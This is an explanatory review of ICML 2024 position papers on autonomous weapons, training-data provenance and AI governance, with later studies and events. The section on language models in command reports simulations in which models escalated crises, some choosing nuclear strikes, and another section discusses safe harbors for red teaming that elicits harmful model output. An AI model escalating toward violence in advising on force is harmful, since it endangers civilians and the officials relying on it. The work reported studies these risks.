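# ICML 2024 position papers on autonomous weapons, data provenance and AI governance

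## The ICML 2024 position paper track and its governance papers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest yearly meetings of AI researchers. Machine learning is the part of AI in which programs improve by training on data, and nearly all current AI systems are built with it. Conferences in this field play much of the role that journals play elsewhere. Researchers submit finished papers, other researchers review them without knowing who wrote them, and the accepted ones are published in the proceedings. The 41st ICML took place in Vienna from 21 to 27 July 2024. According to ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024), 9,095 people attended in person or online, and the main track accepted over 2,600 papers, or 27.5% of submissions.

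The programme also included 75 position papers, which were new to ICML. A position paper argues for what should be done or believed, and reviewers judge it on its argument rather than on new results. The main track had no obvious place for such work, because its call for papers required original research with "novel results of significant interest to the machine learning community" and said that reviewers would weigh how objectively authors had established those results. Even a sound argument that a law requires tests nobody yet knows how to run contains no such result. So the organisers opened a second track with its own rules and appointed the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff to chair it.

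### What the reviewers judged

Wagstaff (2023), in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, asked for papers that would start civil and productive discussion on topics needing the community's input. Her suggestions included the legality of training data, open versus closed models, and the concerns of the AI ethics and AI safety communities. In January 2024, three weeks before the deadline, she posted six review criteria:

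1. The paper clearly states a position on a machine learning topic. A research priority, a call to action or a complaint about ICML's own procedures would all do. New research with no position attached belonged in the main track.
2. It supports the position with clear reasoning, and with evidence "where appropriate".
3. It demonstrates that the topic is important, for example through its scope, timeliness, risks or benefits.
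4. The topic is likely to inspire constructive, useful discussion within the ICML community.
5. The paper is well organised and clearly written.
6. It discusses and cites the literature and events that bear on the position.

To the criterion on discussion Wagstaff added a short sentence: "The reviewer need not agree with the stated position." This matters a good deal for how to read an acceptance. A reviewer who thought a paper's conclusion mistaken could still recommend it with a clear conscience, provided the case was well made and worth having out in public. Acceptance therefore certifies a case worth discussing, and it leaves open whether the case is right. (Acceptance to the main track isn't proof either, but there the reviewers at least had to ask whether the results held up.)

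The closest data on how much evidence counts with reviewers come from the following year. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) collected 191 position papers with public reviews from ICML and from NeurIPS, the other leading machine learning conference. A language model scored how closely each paper tied its argument to something concrete, such as a measurement, benchmark or dataset. These scores had almost no relation to the reviewers' ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match. Only one of the 191 papers stated outright what observation would undermine its position. The study doesn't support the idea that highly rated position papers are especially well evidenced, but it is fairly weak evidence, because it leaves out withdrawn papers and a second language model agreed with the first on only half of the scores.

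ICML did not require the 2024 position papers to address opposing views. For 2025, it required every position paper to include a section called "Alternative Views", in which the authors answer at least one viable opposing position, and made this a review criterion. For 2026, it required positions to be non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives, and reviewers would check that the paper made clear who should take which steps. The 2024 papers were due by 1 February 2024, so their accounts of law and policy describe the situation around that date.

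### Size and influence

ICML's fact sheet doesn't give a submission count for the position track. The organisers had expected an acceptance rate similar to the main track's. If that held, the 75 accepted papers would mean around 270 submissions, but this estimate is based on a forecast and shouldn't be quoted as a statistic.

Position papers made up less than 3% of the accepted papers. They were a mixed group, with titles in the ICML (2024) programme ranging from *A Call for Embodied AI* to *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*. A position paper on differential privacy won one of the conference's Best Paper awards (Vector Institute, *Vector researchers are presenting more than 50 papers at ICML 2024*, 2024). Differential privacy is a family of methods for limiting what a trained model reveals about any one person's data. At the next conference the track stayed about the same size,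 with 73 papers, while the main track grew to 3,260 (ICML, 2025).

The clearest sign of the ICML 2024 track's influence is that it inspired a similar track at NeurIPS, according to Engelhardt and Gorman (2025) in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*. They reported 657 submissions and rejected 140 before review. Some of those 140 were technical papers whose stated position was that everyone should adopt the method they presented. After withdrawals, NeurIPS (2025) fully considered 496 papers and accepted 40, about 8%. The chairs wanted a few papers that they could promote widely. Authors complained that accepting so few papers narrowed the range of views, and the chairs conceded that future tracks should aim to accept more.

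In 2026 the NeurIPS position paper track drew about 970 submissions. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 of them without review after detection software and other evidence, such as the authors' own declarations, indicated that AI had written much of the text. The chairs had required papers to be substantially human-written because they thought heavy use of AI to write argumentative papers brings the research community little benefit.

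### The three papers

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) argues that weapons built on machine learning make wars politically easier to start, and that their military value may lead to misguided security restrictions on AI research. Riley Simmons-Edler, Ryan Badman and Kanaka Rajan of Harvard Medical School wrote the paper with Shayne Longpre of the MIT Media Lab. They presented it as an oral, or talk. Most authors at ICML present only a poster; orals are roughly the top 5% of accepted papers, according to USC Viterbi's *USC at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML)* (2024).

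An autonomous weapons system, which the paper abbreviates as AWS, can select and attack targets with little or no human control. The category is broad, and the slides for Simmons-Edler and colleagues' talk include aircraft from the 57-kilogram V-Bat to the Valkyrie at about 2,500 kilograms, along with ground robots and uncrewed boats. Two other terms are common in debates about these weapons. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve an action before the machine carries it out. A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses, as software that recognises vehicles in camera images does.

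*Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) argues that existing tools for tracing and documenting training data fall short, and that developers, data creators and policymakers should adopt universal standards for data provenance. Longpre was again an author, with Robert Mahari, Naana Obeng-Marnu, William Brannon, Tobin South, Katy Gero, Alex Pentland and Jad Kabbara. Longpre and Pentland were at MIT, whose Initiative on the Digital Economy also published a policy brief on the work. Longpre and colleagues presented the paper as a spotlight poster, one highlighted in the programme.

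Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it, how it was changed and on what terms others may use it. It became a pressing subject with foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained on broad data, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers collect much of that data from the open web, and the people who made it seldom had AI training in mind. Some of them now use an opt-out, a signal from a creator or website that its content should not be used for AI training.

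Anka Reuel of Stanford University and Lisa Soder of the think tank interface wrote *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) with Ben Bucknall and Trond Arne Undheim. They compared policy documents from public institutions in the EU, the US and China with the state of the technology. They argue that governments plan to regulate AI with technical tools that do not yet exist, and that machine learning researchers should help build these tools and bring more expertise into government. They also gave an oral presentation of the paper at ICML.

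Much of what they discuss concerns compute and evaluations. Compute is the hardware and the number of operations that developers use to train or run a model, and regulators like it because they can set a threshold for it. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. This work belongs to technical AI governance, which is technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. Reuel and Bucknall went on to lead a longer survey of the field with over 30 experts, and interface's *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* summarises that survey. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), ICML was hosting its second workshop on the subject by July 2026.

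### Safe harbors and open models

Longpre co-wrote two of the three papers, as well as two other governance papers from the same track. The latter two were oral presentations about who gets to examine and use AI models.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues (2024) argue that AI companies' terms of service deter good-faith testing. The terms forbid users to elicit harmful output from a model, and companies suspend accounts that try. Outside researchers also elicit harmful output to find a model's flaws, a practice known as red teaming, and they fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. Some companies run special access programmes for researchers. Longpre and colleagues consider these an inadequate substitute because the programmes represent few parts of the research community, lack funding and depend on the companies whose products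 are under test. They ask the major developers to commit instead to a legal safe harbor, which protects good-faith researchers from legal reprisal, and a technical one, which protects them from suspension.

A safe harbor for researchers is hard to apply because their prompts may look identical to an abuser's in a company's logs, and anyone can claim good faith after being caught. It therefore works only as well as the procedure for deciding who qualifies. A company that decides this alone keeps the power over its critics that the safe harbor is meant to limit.

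Longpre and colleagues published the proposal together with an open letter urging AI companies to provide such protections. In a talk that October, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) said that over a billion people have access to general-purpose AI and that testing a model before release is not enough because deployed models keep changing. In 2025 he and 33 co-authors had another paper in ICML's position track. Its title, listed among the submissions that Yang and colleagues audited, begins *In-house evaluation is not enough* and calls for outside evaluation and a way to report flaws. That he was still pressing for outside access a year later suggests that he found the companies' response to the first paper inadequate.

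Nine of the safe harbor authors, including Longpre, also worked on the open models paper. A good share of ICML's 2024 governance papers came from one circle of collaborators, so agreement between these papers shouldn't count as agreement between independent groups.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, consider whether governments should restrict open foundation models. The 25 authors call a model open if its weights, the numbers it learns in training, are widely available. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model on their own machines. Users therefore have more freedom to customise it and researchers can inspect it closely, but the developer can no longer monitor or moderate its use. Kapoor and colleagues see significant benefits, with some caveats, for innovation, competition, transparency and the spread of decision-making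 power.

Their main contribution on risks is to focus on marginal risk, which is the harm that open models add beyond what people could already do with existing technology. For example, if closed models and web searches help a scammer write a convincing email just as well as an open model does, then restricting the open model prevents little harm. The authors applied this test to several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and concluded that the research at the time was insufficient to determine how large the marginal risk was.

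Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models turned the paper into a policy brief. The center's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* places the work in the debates over the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order on AI. Readers in those debates could easily mistake the lack of evidence for a large marginal risk for evidence that the risk is small. The lack of evidence is a reason to do the studies, and some will think it a reason to hold off on restrictions meanwhile. The finding also concerns the models of its day, such as Llama 3 and Stable Diffusion XL, so marginal risk has to be assessed again for each more capable model that a developer releases.

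## Whether autonomous weapons make war more likely and endanger AI research

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would make the world less stable even if they worked, because a country could start a war while risking fewer of its own soldiers. They assume that the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would, and they admit that this is optimistic. Most criticism of autonomous weapons instead concerns failures, as when a drone mistakes a bus for a tank and nobody is held responsible.

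### Fewer dead soldiers, more wars

The argument has five steps:

1. Machine learning lets machines take over combat roles from soldiers, and the major militaries intend them to.
2. An attacker that sends machines loses fewer of its own people.
3. The war therefore costs its leaders less support at home.
4. Leaders who expect to pay less for a war start one more readily.
5. Wars become more frequent, and the extra wars can outweigh the lives saved in each.

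The first step was already well supported in early 2024. Simmons-Edler and colleagues counted at least 24 models of loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, across 16 countries. The last step depends on how much machines reduce the deaths per war and how many extra wars they cause, and the paper estimates neither. If machines halved the deaths per war, for example, wars would have to become more than twice as common before total deaths rose.

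"AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research" distinguishes two kinds of conflict. When a strong state faces a weak one, autonomous weapons make invasion politically easier. The weak state can no longer deter the invader by killing its soldiers, so it may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians. Between states of similar strength, the danger is a series of small clashes that seem acceptable because only machines are at risk, though any of them could escalate into a larger war.

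Better engineering doesn't reduce the risk of war, since a more capable weapon replaces more soldiers. The authors' main proposal is therefore that no state should send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence alongside them. They also want international agreement on which levels of autonomy are acceptable, and public reporting on what the weapons do, with access for journalists and independent watchdogs.

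The remedy addresses the problem, but governments would be hard to persuade, because a government that adopts it agrees to lose soldiers it could have spared so that it will be slower to fight. Requiring a human in the loop would be easier to accept but would not have the same effect, because approving every shot from a base a thousand miles away does not put the operator in danger.

### The cost to researchers

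The second argument is that if autonomous weapons become central to national defence, machine learning and robotics will become defence technologies that governments try to keep from rivals. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect visa bans, limits on publication and pressure on universities and companies to do military work. Some of this had begun by 2024. The US had barred some Chinese researchers and blacklisted several Chinese universities for weapons work, and China had made it official policy to fuse military and civilian research.

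The authors think that such restrictions would damage the field and fail anyway, because the code is public and the skills are common. They cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who went on to lead China's rocket programme after the US expelled him early in the Cold War. In their view, military data is the scarce resource. They want governments to guard those datasets and the models trained on them, and to leave basic research alone.

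The authors want universities to require ethics training and administrative oversight for military-funded research, as many already do for industry-funded research. The proposal is modest and doesn't ask universities to refuse military money. Such oversight could stop the worst projects, but it does little about the shift they predict in government grants towards dual-use topics. Even if a university reviews each grant carefully, most of the grants available could still be for drones.

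The two arguments are also in tension, because the more convincingly researchers describe AI weapons as revolutionary, the more reason a defence ministry has to restrict the research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore need the claim that restrictions are futile in order to hold both positions.

### Bans, human judgment and deterrence

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty banning weapons that operate without meaningful human control. The moral argument for a ban is that only a human may decide to take a human life, whatever the results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, contrasts this with the view that machines free of fear and anger might commit fewer war crimes. Since 2021 the Red Cross has called for a narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for limits on the rest. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ideally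 ban weapons that kill without direct human involvement, but by 2024 they thought it was probably too late for a total ban.

US policy rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, to be achieved through testing, operator training and robust design, but does not require a person to control every shot. The case for this approach is that some fights move too fast for a person, and that nobody can steer each drone in a swarm. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, object that the directive is vague about AI. For example, it calls for review after a substantial update to a model but does not define "substantial". *Warfare* (2026) also favors regulation over a pre-emptive ban, largely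 because several states refuse to accept a ban.

The hardest objection to the 2024 paper is deterrence. If an aggressor builds an army of autonomous weapons that conventional forces cannot stop, its neighbours may need autonomous weapons too. The authors concede that fully autonomous weapons "may pragmatically become a necessity" in this case, but add that their contribution doesn't depend on the answer. They seem to dismiss the objection too quickly, because their central claim is about how often wars happen, and cheap machines reduce the cost of defending a country as well as the cost of attacking one. They report that Ukraine's former commander-in-chief considered loitering munitions critical to his country's defence. Their five-step argument covers only the attacker's side and omits that a state able to defend itself at low cost is a less attractive target.

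### Does a lower human cost cause more war?

Nobody can directly compare the wars that states start with and without autonomous weapons, so researchers have tested parts of the argument instead, mostly in studies of remotely piloted drones.

In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke ran survey experiments on Americans and found that drones had "important but nuanced effects" on support for military action. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) identifies a weakness in this kind of study. Leaders may choose drones for missions where ground troops would be in unusual danger, so the choice of weapon is correlated with the kind of conflict. In three new experiments, respondents were led to believe that the weather had determined whether drones or ground troops were used, and support for the attack did not differ between the two. This weakens the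 third step of the argument without refuting it, since a leader who believes, even mistakenly, that casualties lose votes will still behave as the argument predicts.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) provides the best evidence on escalation. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, recruited 28 people with military experience, divided them into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the loss of an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the enemy had shot down a Predator drone. The other three read that it had shot down a crewed plane and killed all four people aboard. All three crewed-plane teams recommended retaliatory military strikes, and none of the drone teams did.

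There were only seven games, but the three teams that lost a crew all proposed strikes and the other four did not. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 35. In a survey, 158 US military officers also favoured a harsher response to the loss of a crewed plane than to the loss of an uncrewed one, even when the pilot was rescued.

The small clashes that worry Simmons-Edler and colleagues may be less likely to grow when only machines are lost. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, accepts that drones make conflict more frequent but argues that they also make it less likely to escalate. Whether this leads to more or fewer large wars depends on the size of each effect, and nobody has measured either. In an invented example, ten clashes a decade each carry a 10% risk of becoming a war, so the expected number of wars per decade is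 1. If machines double the number of clashes and cut the risk to 4%, the expected number falls to 0.8. If they cut the risk only to 6%, it rises to 1.2.

There are two reasons for caution about the wargames. First, Lin-Greenberg notes that states may shoot down more drones once they learn that nobody retaliates, and another of his games supported this. Second, the games tested the loss of a machine but not an attack by one. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues imagine an autonomous weapon on border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If it kills soldiers, it creates the situation in which teams in Lin-Greenberg's games retaliated.

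The evidence on terrorism runs against the 2024 paper. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism or Are They Counterproductive* covers terrorism between 2001 and 2019 in the eighteen countries that had armed drones. Armed drone programmes were linked to significant reductions in terrorism. However, these countries weren't occupying others with armies of machines, which is the case in which the 2024 paper predicts that a defeated population would strike back at civilians.

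The studies make more frequent small clashes plausible and give some reason to doubt that the clashes will escalate. The claim that autonomous weapons make weak states easier to invade is probably the most worrying part of the argument, but it remains almost untested. *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes well beyond this evidence when it reports that "studies suggest" countries are more willing to start conflicts if they can rely on autonomous systems. The experiments measured what survey respondents and wargame players would support, and none observed a country deciding whether to go to war.

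### Language models in command

AI could also make war more likely by giving bad advice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues count command software among autonomous weapons systems, and they cite *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation in that paper, one language model played all eight invented nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

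Rivera and colleagues scored every action, with −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing and 60 for nuclear use, and found initial escalation in all five models. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear strikes made up 0.21% of its actions in that scenario, compared with none for GPT-4 or Claude 2.0 and about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without safety training. The scoring makes escalation easy to find, because one act of posturing cancels out two of de-escalation, though the researchers also report results under other scoring methods. Most of the increases from the start to the end of the simulations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the work a proof of concept.

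Experiments with newer models have not settled the question. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games, and none ever made a concession. GPT-5.2 rarely used them in open-ended games, but it did in every game with a deadline.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much lower rates with a different design. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation, and most of those were threats. When asked the same escalation question five times, the model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

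A general who consults such a model may therefore get different advice from one day to the next, which is a good reason to keep the model away from decisions about force. This reason is separate from the 2024 paper's main argument, because unreliable advice is dangerous however many soldiers are on the battlefield, and better engineering might make the advice more reliable.

### Would chip controls stop the spread?

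The claim that restrictions are futile rests partly on a calculation about hardware. The US limits exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that a weapon needs only a modest chip. Their example is the V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its maker lists an onboard computer that performs 100 trillion operations per second (TOPS), the same as Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, a module for robots. They give the export threshold as 4,800 TOPS and conclude that it is 48 times too high to cover the drone's chip.

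The comparison mixes two units. The 4,800 threshold in the Commerce Department's rule of October 2023 is a score called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's TOPS (trillions of operations per second) by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip that the controls cover, performs about 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 4,992, just over the threshold. The same calculation gives the drone's module a score of about 800. The official score would be nearer 400, because Nvidia's figure of 100 TOPS includes a shortcut that the rule doesn't count. The threshold is therefore six to twelve times the module's score, not 48 times.

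The conclusion still holds for drones, because under that rule a chip at a sixth of the threshold can be exported as freely as one at a forty-eighth. Russia's Lancet, the paper's other example, is in some ways a better one. It is a loitering munition that Ukraine has found hard to defend against, and it tracks targets with an older Nvidia module from the same Jetson family.

The conclusion that export controls are futile is too strong, because it doesn't apply to everything the paper calls an autonomous weapons system. Command software built on large language models runs on the powerful chips that the controls do cover. Export limits could therefore slow a rival's AI planning systems while doing nothing about its drones, though whether that is worth the economic disruption is an open question.

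### What later papers did with the argument

The 2025 paper by Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, published at NeurIPS, is a sequel with a partly new team. Paul Lushenko works at the US Army War College, and Longpre is thanked but is no longer an author. The paper proposes special oversight for any military system that meets two criteria:

- It depends on machine learning to function, in a way that brings AI-specific risks such as misidentifying targets or performing badly in unfamiliar places.
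- The machine learning contributes to targeting or the use of force, or to advice about them, with some degree of autonomy. It makes no difference whether a human oversees it.

The second criterion would cover a system that only recommends targets, which a definition based on full autonomy would miss. The authors then make five recommendations. They would ban AI from controlling nuclear launches and ban "AI generals" that give orders to human soldiers. They want international standards for testing AI weapons, which a voluntary group of states would keep up to date. They ask for legal clarity on when a data centre, a model or even a researcher becomes a lawful military target. They also want universities and companies to declare where their civilian research ends and military work begins.

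The position on human control changed between the 2024 paper and its sequel. The 2024 paper proposed keeping people on the battlefield, backed by strong human-in-the-loop requirements. The sequel rejects any single rule for keeping a human in the loop and would define sufficient oversight by how well a system performs in tests. This is more practical, and armed forces are more likely to accept it. But it doesn't address the 2024 paper's concern that the danger grows as the weapons improve, because the purpose of testing is to make them reliable.

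Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, brought the subject back to ICML's position track with *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They call the 2024 paper a "crucial foundation" and repeat its recommendations, but do not test whether cheaper wars are more frequent.

Fujimoto and Benz's own contribution concerns verification. Under a Cold War missile treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons it gave off. No instrument can measure whether an AI model will escalate a crisis, and a drone's software can change overnight. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting the compute that militaries use and enforcing the limits through monitoring. They offer this as a hypothesis, since nobody has shown that military risk rises with compute. The V-Bat's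 small chip is a reason to doubt that link, at least for drones.

Fujimoto and Benz also respond to sceptics of arms control. Inspections can expose a country's weaknesses to its enemies, and the treaty banning biological weapons has lacked a formal verification system for decades because so much of the research is dual-use. New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz answer that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, which is true, but urgency does not make an agreement easier to reach.

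### Forecasts and events

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected autonomous weapons to take a central role in war within five to ten years, or by 2034 at the latest. Their nearest example, the Pentagon's Replicator programme, was meant to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, but press reports around the deadline put the number delivered in the hundreds. Replacing soldiers with machines is evidently taking longer than planned, which leaves more time to make rules than Simmons-Edler and colleagues feared.

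Governments have made little use of that time. A UN group of government experts had until the end of 2026 to agree on the elements of an international instrument on these weapons. The group works by consensus, so a few unwilling states can block an agreement. In September, *Warfare* still described broad support for a ban, with some states holding out.

The forecast that AI companies would come under pressure to do military work has held up best. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. Anthropic had stated its limits publicly, as both papers recommend, and was penalized for it. However, its stated objection to fully autonomous weapons was that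 current models are not reliable enough to power them. That objection would no longer apply if models became reliable enough, whereas the 2024 paper argues that more capable weapons are more dangerous.

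## Whether AI training data needs one provenance standard

Developers of foundation models often cannot reconstruct where their training data came from. Longpre and colleagues think this matters because a bad choice of data is hard to undo. LAION-5B was among the most widely used collections of captioned images until investigators reported thousands of child sexual abuse images linked to it. Methods for removing the influence of specific data from a trained model are unreliable.

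Tools already exist for checking authenticity, recording consent and documenting datasets. Longpre and colleagues argue that each tool handles only one of these problems and that the tools don't work together, so nobody can look up in one place whether a dataset is genuine, permitted and suitable. They want a consortium of creators, developers, regulators and researchers to unify the existing standards, much as the World Wide Web Consortium did for web pages, but they do not design a new standard themselves.

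### Four partial fixes

**Authenticity.** C2PA, a coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a standard for attaching a signed record to a media file. The record describes who made the file and how they edited it, and includes a short code computed from the file's contents. If someone alters the file, the code no longer matches, which exposes the tampering. But a screenshot doesn't carry the record, so the record is easier to remove than Longpre and colleagues suggest. Each record also covers only one file, while a training set may combine pieces of millions.

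A watermark sits in the content itself. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a method for watermarking text in 2023. Before each word, a hidden rule marks part of the vocabulary as "green", and the model chooses green words more often than it otherwise would. If half the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, give or take 7, so a text with 140 is almost certainly watermarked. Rewording the text moves the count back towards 100. The EU has nonetheless required certain AI systems to mark what they generate with watermarks, metadata or similar means since August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

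**Consent.** A website's robots.txt file lists the folders that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may not visit. It identifies crawlers by name, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, so a site can exclude a company but cannot, for example, allow academic research and forbid commercial models. Compliance is also voluntary. Registries such as Spawning's Do Not Train list let artists register their works directly, including works on websites they don't control, but somebody has to compile the entries and developers have to consult them.

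Dataset makers use forms such as datasheets and data cards to document a dataset's contents, collection and intended uses. The Data Nutrition Label has 55 questions, most with free-text answers that a program cannot easily filter. Nineteen corporations, including IBM and Walmart, produced a shorter, structured format through the Data & Trust Alliance. These forms hold far more detail than robots.txt, but few people have a strong reason to fill them in, and nobody routinely checks the answers.

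**Libraries.** Longpre and colleagues compare three libraries, which gather data or its documentation in one searchable place. Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, has enormous coverage. Its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains in a single crawl. The archive's records are accurate but contain little beyond a page's address and when the crawler captured it. Hugging Face, where researchers share models and datasets, also has broad coverage, but its descriptions are uneven and often wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI and legal experts that includes Longpre, is detailed and accurate but covers only popular text datasets.

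Achieving all three qualities is hard mostly because someone has to read the papers and licenses behind each dataset. A common standard would make that work easier to share and reuse, but people would still have to do it for the thousands of datasets that already exist.

### Tracing a license through a merger

The paper asks five things of a unified framework:

- It covers every medium and every source.
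- Users can verify its metadata, or at least judge how reliable the metadata is.
- Its information is structured, so that programs can search, filter and combine it.
- It can take in new kinds of metadata and the requirements of different countries.
- It keeps links from each dataset to the sources behind it, however often people repackage them.

Suppose a developer merges quiz questions, encyclopedia extracts and chatbot answers. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reduces each license to three features and, where several licenses apply, takes the strictest value of each feature. One of the features is "share-alike", which means that anyone who publishes an adapted version must use the same license.

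| Data | License | Commercial use | Credit required | Share-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions | CC BY | Yes | Yes | No |
| Encyclopedia extracts | CC BY-SA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot answers | CC BY-NC | No | Yes | No |
| Merged dataset | Strictest of each | No | Yes | Yes |

A company that wants to sell its model can't use the whole merged dataset, because the chatbot answers in it are restricted. If the links to the sources are intact, the company can trace the restriction to those answers, remove them and use the rest. But if someone has uploaded the merged file under a single permissive label, the company will probably never learn about the restriction.

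The strictest-value rule is a cautious guide to using the merged data, but it can't replace a legal judgment about sharing it. In this example, CC BY-SA requires adapted versions to permit commercial use, and CC BY-NC forbids it. If the merger counts as an adaptation, no license can satisfy both, and the developer may not publish the merged dataset at all.

### What the audits found

The position paper draws on an audit by Mahari and colleagues of 44 collections containing 1,858 fine-tuning datasets. Fine-tuning is a later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. With legal experts, the auditors looked up the license each dataset's creators had chosen and compared it with the license labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code.

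Between 69% and 72% of the datasets had no license label on these sites. After the audit, 31% still had no known license. If a developer merged three datasets picked at random, the chance of knowing all three licenses would be about 3% from the sites' labels and 33% from the audit.

Mahari and colleagues also report that 66% of Hugging Face's license labels were in the wrong category, and they call the situation a crisis. In about three-quarters of these mismatches, the site listed no license and the auditors found one, which supports a milder reading of the figure. The more harmful error is a label that permits commercial use when the real license doesn't. Hugging Face had 122 of these, which is 7% of all the datasets but 28% of the 432 that the audit classed as non-commercial or academic-only. A common cause was mistaking the license on a project's code for a license on its data.

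Some of those classifications are open to dispute. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to build competing models from its output, and the auditors counted these terms as a non-commercial license. The terms may not bind someone who found the output online and never agreed to them.

For the Initiative's next audit, *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied the websites behind three large text collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They selected nearly 4,000 of the largest domains and 10,000 at random, then used the Internet Archive to recover monthly copies of each domain's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

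In the final year, the share of text that robots.txt closed to AI crawlers rose from about 1% to 5–7% across the whole collections, and from under 3% to 20–33% among the largest domains, with news sites prominent. Terms of service restricted around half of the text, though most crawlers don't read them.

The robots.txt figures should be read with care, because the auditors counted a site as closed if it fully blocked even one of the AI organisations they tracked. Among the largest domains in C4, sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the text, Google's AI crawler from 9.8% and Meta's from 4.1%. So most of this text was still open to most developers, and the least-known crawlers had an advantage. About 4.5% of sites mistakenly blocked crawler names that Anthropic doesn't recognise and left its real crawler unblocked.

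These findings support the position paper's complaint about robots.txt. The restrictions multiplied just after OpenAI and Google announced names that websites could block. Creators will evidently adopt a signal that takes only a few lines of text, but a full provenance record would require much more work from them.

### Who objects, and why

Developers have the most obvious reason to resist, since a list of sources would help anyone who wants to sue them. Longpre and colleagues accept that the law currently rewards secrecy, and suggest a legal safe harbor for organisations that disclose their data. This is separate from the protection for outside testers that Longpre proposed in another paper in the track.

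The paper doesn't specify which claims the safe harbor would block, so readers can't yet judge the proposal. If it blocked copyright claims, creators would find out that a company had used their work but couldn't claim payment, even though compensation is one of the paper's reasons for wanting provenance records. If it blocked only fines, developers would still face copyright claims, which are their main fear.

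That fear has since become more reasonable. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The part of the case that cost Anthropic money depended on where the copies came from, which a provenance record would show. Another judge ruled for Meta that same week, largely because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Neither ruling covers the position paper's separate argument about fine-tuning data. People write such data specifically to train models, so a developer who trains on it without permission can hardly claim to be using it for a new purpose.

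Companies also object that their choice of data is a trade secret. xAI made this argument when it sued to stop AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training datasets.

Longpre and colleagues also concede that a burdensome standard could entrench large companies by imposing costs that only they can bear. They leave the problem open, and it is a good reason to scale the requirements to the size of the developer.

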